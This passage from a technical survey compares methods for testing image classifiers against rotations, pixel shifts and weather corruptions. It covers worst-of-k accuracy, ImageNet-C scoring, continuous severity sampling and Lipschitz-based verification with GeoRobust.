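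The filling used for the gaps left by rotating or shifting an image does affect grid results, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations with black filling scored 59.9% on the grid when the test also used black, but 40.6% when the test filled the gaps by mirroring the edge of the image. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 57.0% with black and 52.6% with mirroring. A network can therefore do well on a grid partly because it has learned to ignore one kind of filling.

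(The same experiment puts the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8.1% on the black-filled grid, against 2.8% in the main results, although its accuracy on untransformed pictures is identical. A coarser grid could produce such a difference.)

### What worst-of-k accuracy measures

An image with failure fraction $p(x)$ survives one random draw with probability $1-p(x)$. The draws are independent, so it survives $k$ of them with probability $(1-p(x))^k$. Averaging over images gives the expected worst-of-k accuracy:

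$$A_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p(x))^k\big].$$

With $k=1$, $A_k$ is average-case accuracy. As $k$ grows, sampling eventually finds a failure for every image with a positive failure fraction, so $A_k$ approaches the share of images with $p(x)=0$. That limit equals worst-case accuracy, apart from isolated failures like the one at exactly 7°.

The average failure fraction is not enough to calculate $A_k$. Under random draws, the CIFAR-10 network was wrong 39.1% of the time. If every image had failed at 39.1% of settings, worst-of-10 accuracy would have been $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%, but the measured accuracy was 20.1%. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1.0%, but the measured accuracy was 47.8%.

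The gap arises because some images fail more often than others. An image that fails at nearly every setting adds a lot to the average failure rate, but it counts as only one failure under worst-of-k. If such images account for many of the failures, the others must fail less often than average, and those are the images that the model classifies correctly in all ten draws. Because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$, Jensen's inequality implies that any spread in the failure fractions makes $A_k$ higher than it would be if all images shared the average.

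For example, if 22% of images fail at 1% of settings and the other 78% fail at half of them, average accuracy is 60.8% and worst-of-10 accuracy is 20.0%, both very close to the CIFAR-10 results. Many other mixtures would fit too, but all of them must include some images that rarely fail. An image that fails at a fifth of settings or more has at most an 11% chance of being classified correctly on all ten draws, so for worst-of-10 accuracy to reach 20.1%, at least a tenth of the images must fail at less than a fifth of settings.

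The network classified 20% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all ten random draws, but only 2.8% correctly at all 775 grid points. At least 86% of the images that passed the random test therefore fail somewhere on the grid.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the spread directly by counting the grid points at which each image failed. Among digits that the standard network classified correctly when untransformed, about 10% failed at a fifth or more of the grid points. They summarise that most images fail under only a small number of transformations, while a significant fraction fail under 20% or more. The claim about most images seems not to fit the standard CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified four out of five images at least once in ten random draws.

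Two extreme cases show what repeated draws on the same image add. In one collection, 1% of images fail at every setting and the rest never fail. In the other, every image fails at 1% of settings. Average-case accuracy is 99% for both, so testing each image with a single draw cannot distinguish them, however many images are tested. With 100 draws per image, worst-of-100 accuracy is still 99% in the first collection but $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, in the second. With 1,000 draws, accuracy in the second collection falls almost to zero.

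In the first collection, a developer could look at the 1% of pictures the classifier gets wrong and perhaps find that they are blurred or mislabelled. The second collection has no such group, and an attacker who can choose the camera angle could make the classifier fail on any picture.

### How many draws find a failing region

To find at least one failure with probability $c$ on an image with failure fraction $p$, the tester needs $(1-p)^k\le 1-c$, or

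$$k\ge\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p=1\%$ and $c=95\%$, this gives 299 draws.

| Share of settings that fail | Draws for a 95% chance of a failure | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small $p$, the values in the 95% column are close to $3/p$ because they come from solving the zero-failure bound for the number of draws instead of the failure rate. For one image, worst-of-10 has a 95% chance of finding a failure only if at least 26% of settings fail. If 1% of settings fail, the chance is just under 10%.

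Random sampling has to be repeated for each image. If each of 10,000 images fails at 1% of settings, testing each one at 299 random settings takes about three million queries and still misses the failures on roughly 500 images. The correct worst-case accuracy is zero because every image fails at some setting, but the test would report about 5%.

### Grids and random draws as parameters are added

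A grid always hits any block of failing settings that is at least as wide as the grid spacing in every parameter. On ImageNet, the smallest such block spans 2° of rotation and 12 pixels of shift along each axis, which makes it 1/480 of the search range. A set of 775 random draws has about an 80% chance of hitting a block of this size, so the grid is better here.

Random sampling can do better than the grid when the failing region is thin. Suppose the classifier fails on a picture at every shift, but only within a band of angles 1° wide. The band covers a 60th of the range, eight times as much as the block above. But the grid's angles are 2° apart, so the band has an even chance of lying between two of them, and trying 25 shifts at each angle doesn't help. The random draws use 775 different angles, and the chance that all of them miss the band is about two in a million.

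Adding a fourth parameter with 31 values increases the grid from 775 points to 24,025. If failures don't depend on that parameter, the same share of the range fails as before, so a tester sampling at random needs no more draws.

Random sampling becomes less effective as parameters are added if every parameter matters. If an image fails only when each parameter lies in a particular fifth of its range, 0.8% of the parameter space fails with three parameters and 0.0064% with six. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure rises from 373 to about 46,800. A grid with a spacing of one fifth of the range has six values per parameter, counting both ends, so it has 216 points for three parameters and 46,656 for six. With six parameters, the two methods need about the same number of evaluations.

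The number of random draws needed to find a failure depends on the share of the transformation range where the model fails, and not directly on the number of parameters. But that share often shrinks as parameters are added, so the common claim that random search avoids the difficulty of higher dimensions is only partly right. For one rotation and two shifts, a grid is small enough to run in full and gives the same result on every run.

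### Training on the worst of ten draws

Developers can also use random search in training. The usual method, data augmentation, applies one random transformation to each training picture. In worst-of-10 training, the developer tries ten random transformations each time a picture comes up and trains on the one with the highest loss. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this makes training take roughly six times as long.

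| ImageNet network | Untransformed | One random draw | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation raised average accuracy by five percentage points but worst-case accuracy on the grid by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on untransformed pictures by ten points. A developer who measured only random draws would have seen a clear improvement and missed how little the worst case had changed. On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised grid accuracy much more, from 2.8% to 58.9%, and worst-of-10 training raised it to 69.2%.

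More draws during training seem to help little. Yang and colleagues found that going from 10 draws to 20 roughly tripled training time for a small gain. They improved CIFAR-10 grid accuracy more, from 71.2% to 77.5%, by also penalising the network when its output for the transformed picture differed from its output for the original.

All of these networks are now outdated, and their accuracies are a poor guide to the models people use today, but the differences between the test methods still hold.

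### Shifts of a single pixel

The ImageNet grid spaces its shifts 12 pixels apart, so it leaves most positions untested. This may not matter much for small images, where Yang and colleagues saw only minor reductions in accuracy with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations. There is more reason to worry about larger images, because Azulay and Weiss found that shifts of one pixel can cause failures.

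Their highest figure, 30%, comes from shrinking each picture to about 100 pixels and placing it on a black background, which is not how people normally use these networks. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel diagonally, the predictions of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three widely used networks of the time, changed in 5% to 14% of cases. The figure for the same architecture could differ between two software packages, as it did for ResNet50, with 6% in one and 14% in the other.

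Azulay and Weiss trace the problem to subsampling. Many layers in an image network keep only every second position of their input to save computation. When a feature detector responds sharply at one position, such a layer passes on the response only if it falls on an even pixel, so moving the picture by one pixel can switch the feature on or off. Stacking these layers makes the effect worse. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined subsampling factor is 60, so they expect the network to behave exactly the same for only one in $60^2$, or 3,600, possible shifts.

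Blurring the signal before each subsampling step should prevent this, but Azulay and Weiss found that it only partly solved the problem. More data augmentation was also only a partial solution, because the networks learned invariance to shifts only for images similar to those in the training set.

Shifman and Weiss revisited the question with newer models, including DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, and open-CLIP, trained on two billion pairs of pictures and captions. Using the sliding window described earlier, they shifted 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays in view throughout. The table gives the share of pictures whose predicted label stayed the same.

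| Model | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

Widening the range of shifts from one pixel to nine lowers DINOv2's accuracy by less than two points under random shifts but by more than nine under the worst shift. Worst-case accuracy can only fall as the range widens, because every extra position is another chance for the model to fail.

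With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2 changes its label 4.1% of the time on average, and 15.8% of pictures have at least one shift that changes it. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that these vulnerable pictures change label at about a quarter of all shifts on average. A modest number of random draws would therefore expose many of them.

Shifman and Weiss's most striking finding is that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of pictures in the best models. They compared the model's internal representation of the shifted picture with those of 1,300 other pictures from the same class, and counted the picture as affected if its closest match changed. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 38% of pictures but the label for only 6.5%. The larger figure matters to someone who builds an image search on top of the model, but it is not a classification error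 rate.

They also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The program scores every possible smaller crop of the picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, the chance that a shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels can change the selected crop is at most

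$$1-\left(\frac{n-c+1-2\Delta}{n-c+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the width of the picture and $c$ the width of the crop. For a 140-pixel crop from a 224-pixel picture, this guarantees the same output for 91% of pictures at one pixel but only 42% at nine. In practice the labels were much more stable than that, because networks often give the same answer for different crops. DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for almost 99% of pictures, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

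*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) is a more recent attempt that changes the network itself, in this case a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and have become the most common design for large vision models. Michaeli and Soudry searched every whole-pixel cyclic shift of up to six pixels in each direction, 169 positions in all.

| XCiT-Small on ImageNet | Untransformed | Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | Worst case, whole-pixel grid | Worst case, half-pixel grid |
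|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The standard network loses 11 points to shifts of at most 3% of the picture's width. The adaptive-sampling version guarantees the same output under every whole-pixel cyclic shift, so it loses nothing on the whole-pixel grid, but it loses three points on a grid with half-pixel steps. The alias-free version has no perfect guarantee but loses little on either grid, and it also beat the other networks when Michaeli and Soudry simulated real camera shifts. It took 487 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the standard version.

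### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models multiple-choice questions about pictures before and after small transformations. They report the share of transformed pictures for which the answer changed and the share of original pictures for which at least one transformation changed it.

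| Qwen3-VL-2B | Variants per picture | Answers changed, all variants | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling to 90% | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Cyclic sideways shift, up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |

The two measures are necessarily the same when each picture has only one variant. A rotation changes the answer about twice as often as a shift does, but both affect about 17% of pictures because each picture was tested with eight shifts and only two rotations. Comparing transformations by the last column alone would make rotations and shifts look equally harmful.

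Average accuracy hides nearly all of the effect of the shifts. Out of almost 28,000 answers, the shifts changed 694 from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, even though the answer depended on position for one picture in six.

Larger models were not more stable. Gemma-3-12B answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 47% for Gemma-3-4B, but shifts changed at least one of its answers for 36% of pictures, compared with 23% for the smaller model. For rotations, the figures were 34% and 23%. Wani and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-2B changed at least one answer for 38% of pictures across all transformations. These include writing text on the picture, such as "Answer is B", so the 38% doesn't measure the effect of rotations and shifts alone.

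Their transformations are a short fixed list, with two angles, no vertical shifts and no combination of rotation and shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* found failures scattered between the ends of the angle range and many that needed both a rotation and a shift, so a search over the full range would probably find changed answers for more pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses the same two angles and eight shifts among its 27 variants per picture, and enlarges the canvas when rotating so that no content is lost.

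Some of the changed answers may be correct. If the question is which object is on the left, a cyclic shift can move that object to the right edge. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that rotations and shifts can affect questions about position. As a check, they ran a small test on 100 pictures, using changes that can't move anything. Blurring changed 8% of answers and JPEG compression changed 7%, similar to the rates for shifts, while brightness or contrast changes altered less than 2%.

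*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a larger scale, with mild distortions of shape or resolution often reducing vision-language models' accuracy more than colour changes or noise that look much worse to a person. The paper suggests this happens because the models split the image into patches, and distortions that disturb the contents of the patches do more harm than changes that leave the layout alone.

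## Brightness and weather: fixed severity levels, continuous sampling and search

A tester searching for the worst-case snow, rain or fog has to choose which details to vary. There are far more of these than in a rotation, which has only an angle, because a snowfall has thousands of flakes, each with its own position. The tester also has to decide how heavy the weather may get, because heavy enough weather will hide any object. Researchers have mostly made both choices in advance by testing at a few preset severity levels, with one random pattern per picture.

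### ImageNet-C and its score

ImageNet-C alters the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered copies of the collection, or 3.75 million pictures. For fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture by repeatedly filling in midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount. Every picture gets its own cloud, but the benchmark contains only one foggy version of each picture at each level.

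To score a classifier on corruption $c$, the tester adds up its error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five severity levels $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The division keeps the corruptions that cause the most errors from dominating the overall score. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and the widely used ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

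Adding up the levels hides where the errors occur. Take two imaginary classifiers in fog:

| Error rate at fog level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Plain average | Average if fog is mostly light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 14.4% |
| Classifier B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 7.0% |

Models A and B get the same corruption error. But if the five severity levels make up 70%, 20%, 7%, 2% and 1% of the fog where the system is used, B makes half as many errors as A, although it is much worse in the thickest fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score weights all five levels equally. A tester who keeps the error rates for each level can reweight them later, which is impossible with the mean corruption error (mCE) alone.

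Averaging over corruptions can also change which model looks better. VGG-19 had a higher mCE than ResNet-18, 88.9% against 84.7%, but a slightly lower corruption error in fog, 75% against 78%.

The mCE also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered pictures, and its corruption error for brightness was 57%, so nearly all of its advantage under brightness changes was already present without them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which counts only the increase in errors over unaltered pictures. ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

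Preset levels still suit comparisons between models, because every model sees the same pictures. If two models have error rates of about 30%, and one is right and the other wrong on 5% of 50,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is about 0.1 percentage points. If each model had its own random sample of 50,000 pictures, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. A tester can get the same benefit from random severities by drawing them once and saving the pictures for every model. The comparison is fair only if no model was trained on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training because it makes a model look more robust than it is.

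### Sampling severity continuously

Five levels leave gaps. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured how large those gaps are and built a test that fills most of them. They use an image-quality index called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which estimates how much of the information that a person could extract from the original picture is still there after the change. It is 1 for an unaltered picture and can exceed 1 if the change makes the picture clearer. They define the visual change as

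$$\Delta_v=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture, so 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing of the original remains.

The test works as follows:

1. Pick a random picture, draw the corruption parameter uniformly from its whole domain, and apply it.
2. Calculate $\Delta_v$ for the result and put the picture into one of 40 bins.
3. After 50,000 pictures, calculate the classifier's accuracy in each bin.
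4. Fit a smooth curve that can only fall as $\Delta_v$ rises. The area under this curve is the robustness score.

The score is an average accuracy that gives every degree of visual change equal weight, regardless of how many test pictures show it. This weighting matters because equal steps in a parameter do not produce equal steps in appearance. When Shen and colleagues drew brightness values uniformly, most of the pictures had a visual change between 0.6 and 0.9.

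A bin counts as covered if it contains at least 20 pictures. The table shows the share of bins covered by ImageNet-C and by the paper's own test sets.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C, five levels | Continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |

Continuous sampling covers more bins with a fifth as many pictures, 50,000 instead of 250,000 per corruption. Its coverage is lower for shot noise because the noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so uniform draws rarely produce a small visual change. The published shares are multiples of 1/39 rather than 1/40, presumably because the last bin holds only pictures with a visual change of exactly 1. Coverage is a weak requirement, though, because a bin with 20 pictures and an accuracy of 50% has a standard error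 of 11 percentage points. Where data are thin, the curve therefore depends heavily on neighbouring bins.

The gaps affected the ranking of models. ImageNet-C contains almost no pictures with Gaussian noise and a visual change below 0.5. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise pictures, but one was more accurate over the continuous range. In another pair of networks, the one with the higher ImageNet-C accuracy had the lower continuous score. Shen and colleagues conclude that preset levels can leave robustness problems undetected. This is true of weaknesses at mild severities, but the continuous score also relies on a convention, since it gives every degree of visual change equal weight. They note that a tester could choose other weights, for example to favour heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

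The continuous range includes pictures that nobody can recognise, so a perfect score is impossible. To find out what is achievable, Shen and colleagues showed pictures to 7,718 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. They compared the results with those of 21 networks on 14 corruptions. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, though the three best networks did better than people on Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.85.

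Frost is the only weather effect among the 14 corruptions. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 43% accuracy over the continuous range of frost, and fine-tuning it on about 12,000 pictures raised this to 58%. The training and test pictures came from the same frost generator, so the gain may not carry over to real frost.

VIF compares the two pictures position by position, so it does not suit rotations and shifts, and Shen and colleagues limit their method to changes in pixel values. Their method is also unsuited to finding isolated failures, because its fitted curve can only fall as severity increases. If a classifier fails at moderate severity and recovers at higher severity, the curve smooths out the dip.

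### When the worst value is the end of the range

Suppose that for each picture $x$ there is a fog density $d^*(x)$ below which the classifier is always right and above which it is always wrong. If the test allows densities from 0 to $D$, every picture that fails anywhere also fails at $D$. Worst-case accuracy, accuracy at the worst single setting and accuracy at the end of the range are then the same:

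$$A_{\text{worst}}=A_{\text{single}}=a(D)=\Pr\big(d^*(x)>D\big).$$

One query per picture gives the exact worst case, so searching over density adds nothing. The result depends on the tester's choice of $D$, the upper end of the density range. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising $D$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers worst-case accuracy from 50% to 20%, but lowers average accuracy over the range only from 75% to 60%.

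Researchers disagree about where the range should end, even for ImageNet-C. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of vision models, leaves out level 5 because it often obscures the object. Level 5 is also where CLIP, one of the models tested, lost the most accuracy. Dropping level 5 from the fog table would raise Classifier B's accuracy at the end of the range from 20% to 50% without any change to the classifier.

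A measured human threshold is a better basis for choosing a bound. For frost on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues found a threshold at a visual change of 0.84. A range ending at 0.84 would include one of the frosted example pictures that Shen and colleagues print, which has a visual change of 0.71, but exclude another at 0.96.

The argument requires each picture to have a threshold, and a steady fall in overall accuracy does not show that one exists. Suppose that 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of pictures fail at levels 1 to 5, but that no picture fails at more than one level. Accuracy falls steadily to 75% at level 5, but the model gets only 25% of pictures right at all five levels. Testers can check for this without running more tests by recording which pictures fail at each level and comparing accuracy at level 5 with the share of pictures that never fail. If the random pattern also changes between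 levels, a picture may fail at level 3 and pass at level 4 just because the cloud pattern at level 4 is easier. Keeping the pattern fixed while the density rises removes this complication.

Results on ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, give some reason to doubt that thresholds are always this simple. The benchmark contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example in brightness or snow. The score is the probability that the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. For gradual changes of scale, this probability was 15.6% for ResNet-18, or nearly five label changes per picture on average over 30 steps. A classifier that was right up to a threshold could still switch between wrong labels beyond it, but so many changes make a single threshold unlikely. However, this figure is for scale, and the classifier may behave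 more regularly as haze gradually thickens.

Some researchers call the end of the range the "worst" case without searching the range. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested invisible watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated pictures so that a detector can identify them. They altered the pictures in 30 ways under two settings. "Random" draws the strength of each change uniformly from a range, and "Worst" uses the most severe value, typically one end of that range. They measured how many watermarks the detector still found when it was set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

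| Watermarks detected | Random strength | "Worst" strength |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O, all changes | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| WAM, all changes | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| WAM, combined changes | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| WAM, colour changes | 81.29% | 84.00% |

Testing WAM, a watermark from Meta, at the most severe setting revealed a weakness to combined changes that testing at random strengths mostly missed. But WAM did better at the "worst" colour strengths than at random ones, so some milder colour changes must have been more damaging. Gowal and colleagues note that the strongest setting may not be the hardest, and that networks may be more vulnerable to small rotations than to turns of 90°, 180° or 270°. Their "Worst" figures are accuracies at preset values, so searching the same ranges for the worst case could only give equal or lower accuracies.

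Brightness is the clearest example of how testing at one extreme can be the wrong choice. Its range has two ends, and Hu and colleagues observed that brightening can help with a dark picture but harm a bright one. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, 20 dark ones fail only when darkened by the maximum amount, and 15 bright ones fail only when brightened by the same amount. Accuracy is then 80% at the dark end and 85% at the bright end. The worst single setting gives 80%, if no setting in between is more damaging, but worst-case accuracy is at most 65% because 35 different pictures fail at one end or the other.

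If the model gets each picture right over one unbroken range of brightness that includes the original, two queries per picture, at the darkest and brightest settings tested, give the exact worst case. Checking this assumption with a full grid of 21 evenly spaced brightness values takes only 21,000 queries for 1,000 pictures, and the grid also shows any failures between those two settings.

### Searching over weather

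Weather can have a few physical parameters as well as a pattern. The standard physical model of fog makes the colour $I$ that reaches the camera a mixture of the object's own colour $J$ and the colour of the fog $A$:

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta D}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta D}),$$

where $D$ is now the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With $\beta=0.03$ per metre, 55% of the light from a car 20 metres away gets through, but only 5% from a car 100 metres away. The density at which the correct label stops being reasonable therefore depends on how far away the object is. A tester who knows the distances can search over $\beta$ and the fog's brightness with a small grid, just as for rotations. ImageNet photographs come without distances, which is one reason to use a random texture instead.

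With a random texture, each picture has a failure fraction (the share of patterns that cause an error) even at a single density. A tester can search by drawing many patterns, usually by changing the seed, the starting number of the random generator. Suppose that for every picture, 2% of fog patterns at the highest allowed density cause an error. One rendering per picture gives an accuracy of 98%. Ten renderings give a worst-of-10 accuracy of 82%, a hundred give 13%, and three hundred give 0.2%. More patterns would lower the figure further, so "worst-case accuracy over fog patterns" is hard to interpret without the number of patterns tried.

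ImageNet-C adds one cloud to each picture, which is enough to estimate the average failure rate but can't show whether a few pictures account for most of the failures. Testing each picture at a single random rotation has the same limitation.

Changing the seed is also a blind search. Seeds 17 and 18 produce unrelated clouds, so a near miss at seed 17 doesn't help choose the next seed. A guided search has to change the random numbers behind the pattern, a few at a time. Multilevel splitting does this while preserving their distribution, so it searches for failures among patterns that the generator would actually produce.

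Optimising the whole pattern drops that restriction. A fog layer with one value per pixel has 50,176 values for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, far too many for a grid. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), the fog and snow generators are differentiable, so the tester can calculate how a small change in each value would affect the network's output and adjust all the values together to push the network towards a chosen wrong label. The paper aims to test whether defences against ordinary pixel attacks also work against unfamiliar ones, not to estimate how often weather causes errors. It also compares optimised patterns with random ones from the same generators, which helps to separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the fog or snow itself.

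*Distracting Downpour* (2023) applies optimised weather to optical flow, the task of estimating how each point in a scene moves between two video frames. The search adjusts all the parameters of snow, rain and sparks, while the fog stays static in the scene. The paper measures damage as the average distance between the motion estimated from the clean frames and the motion estimated from the altered ones, whether or not the original estimate was right. Methods that had resisted small changes to individual pixels were particularly vulnerable to optimised weather, so robustness to such changes is poor evidence of robustness to weather patterns, at least in this task.

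### Could optimised weather occur naturally?

An optimised pattern may look like fog even though real fog would almost never form it. Suppose a failure requires the fog over 30 patches of the picture to be thick or thin in one particular arrangement, and that each patch is independently equally likely to be either. Random fog would have this arrangement with probability $1/2^{30}$, about one in a billion. The picture would still look like ordinary uneven fog, because no single patch looks unusual.

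Several researchers have tried to keep artificial weather plausible. *fakeWeather* (2022) builds masks from patterns in pictures of how rain, snow and hail look on a camera lens. Its attacks use no information about the network, not even its outputs, so they are preset tests rather than searches. They caused noticeable numbers of errors in the networks tested. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) adds natural-looking generated fog to existing road scenes to disturb driving models, partly because arranging real changes in the environment would take too much human effort in large-scale testing. Both papers support the claim that weather-like changes can cause errors without fine-tuning individual pixels, but realistic appearance and successful attacks don't show how common such weather is.

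A tester can check how much a failure depends on the exact fog pattern by redrawing a tenth of the random values behind it, many times, and counting how often the failure persists. If it nearly always does, the pattern belongs to a larger group of damaging patterns that ordinary sampling may also reach; if it rarely does, the optimisation has probably found a rare arrangement. The tester can also run the classifier on random patterns at the same density. A classifier that fails on 40% of them has a problem with fog in general, but if it fails on an optimised pattern and on none of 10,000 random ones, fog alone would rarely trigger that failure.

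This comparison still depends on the generator. Real fog thickens with distance, and real snowflakes move between video frames, so a generator that ignores these effects may rarely produce patterns that are common outdoors. Ten thousand samples without a failure would then be evidence of a low failure rate only on the generator's own fog.

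## Global optimisation and guarantees about untested parameters

A finite search can miss failures between the parameter values it tests, whether those values come from the 775-point grid or from less regularly spaced random draws. To rule out failures at untested values, a tester needs to know something about how the classifier behaves between the tested ones, and a limit on how fast its output can change is enough.

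### A limit on the rate of change

Let $m(\theta)$ be the lead of the correct label, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other label. (This is the margin used in multilevel splitting with the sign reversed, so the classifier fails when the lead drops to zero.) A Lipschitz constant is a number $L$ for which

$$|m(\theta)-m(\theta')|\le L\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

holds for every pair of parameter values in the range. If the tester tries angles at a spacing of $h$, every untested angle lies within $h/2$ of a tested one, so its lead is at most $Lh/2$ lower.

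Suppose the lead changes by at most 0.05 per degree and the tester tries an angle every 2°. Every untested angle is then within 1° of a tested one, so its lead is at most 0.05 lower. If every tested lead exceeds 0.05, the classifier is right at every angle in the range.

Smaller leads require more queries, but only nearby. If the leads at 10° and 12° are 0.03 and 0.06, the classifier might fail somewhere between them. A query at 11° rules this out if the lead there exceeds 0.025, because the gaps between tested angles are now half as wide.

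With several parameters, the possible falls in the lead add up. On ImageNet, the 775-point grid has steps of 2° and 12 pixels, so an untested point within the grid's range is at most 1° and 6 pixels in each direction from the nearest grid point. If the lead changes by at most 0.05 per degree and 0.01 per pixel in each direction, it can fall by up to $0.05\times1+0.01\times6+0.01\times6=0.17$ from its value at that grid point. Halving all three spacings halves this figure but takes about eight times as many queries.

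The proof is invalid if the value used for $L$ is too small, while a value that is too large keeps the proof valid but requires larger leads or a finer grid. If the lead drops from 0.5 to zero within 0.01°, as it might at the edge of a very narrow band of failures, then $L$ is at least 50 per degree. Tested leads of 0.5 would then rule out failures only if the tested angles were less than 0.02° apart, which means more than 3,000 angles between −30° and 30°.

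### How GeoRobust searches

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, built a search tool called GeoRobust on this idea. It needs only the classifier's output scores, and it searches over rotation, scaling and shifts together. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that the allowed combinations fill a unit cube. The centre of the cube is the unaltered image, and the first query goes there.
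2. Along each of the box's longest sides, query two more points, a third of the side's length from the centre in either direction. Then cut the box into smaller boxes with the queried points at their centres.
3. Choose which boxes to divide next. A box qualifies if there is some rate of change at which it could contain a lower lead than any other box. This favours small boxes with a low lead and large boxes that the search has barely explored.
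4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size. Throughout, keep the lowest lead found so far, which is an upper bound on the true minimum, and an estimate of how much lower the minimum could be.

The rules for dividing and choosing boxes come from DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation algorithm that does not require the value of $L$. Wang and colleagues let the search pick several boxes of each size per round, because a graphics processor can evaluate a batch of images almost as quickly as a single image. Evolutionary and Bayesian search also use the results of earlier queries, but given enough rounds, GeoRobust would divide every box down to the minimum size.

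In an example with only rotation, between −30° and 30°, GeoRobust first queries 0°, −20° and 20° and finds leads of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It then divides the box from 10° to 30° and queries 13.3° and 26.7°, where the leads are 0.3 and 0.1. The lowest lead so far is 0.1, in a box that extends 3.3° to either side of 26.7°. The steepest slope between a centre and the points queried around it is 0.4 over 20°, or 0.02 per degree. GeoRobust therefore estimates that the lead falls no lower than $0.1-0.02\times3.3$, or about 0.03. Because this estimate is positive, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

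### What the guarantee assumes

If the true limit in this example were 0.05 per degree, the lead could fall to −0.07 in the box around 26.7° and to −0.1 in the large box around −20°. The classifier could then misclassify the image in either box, even though GeoRobust has verified it.

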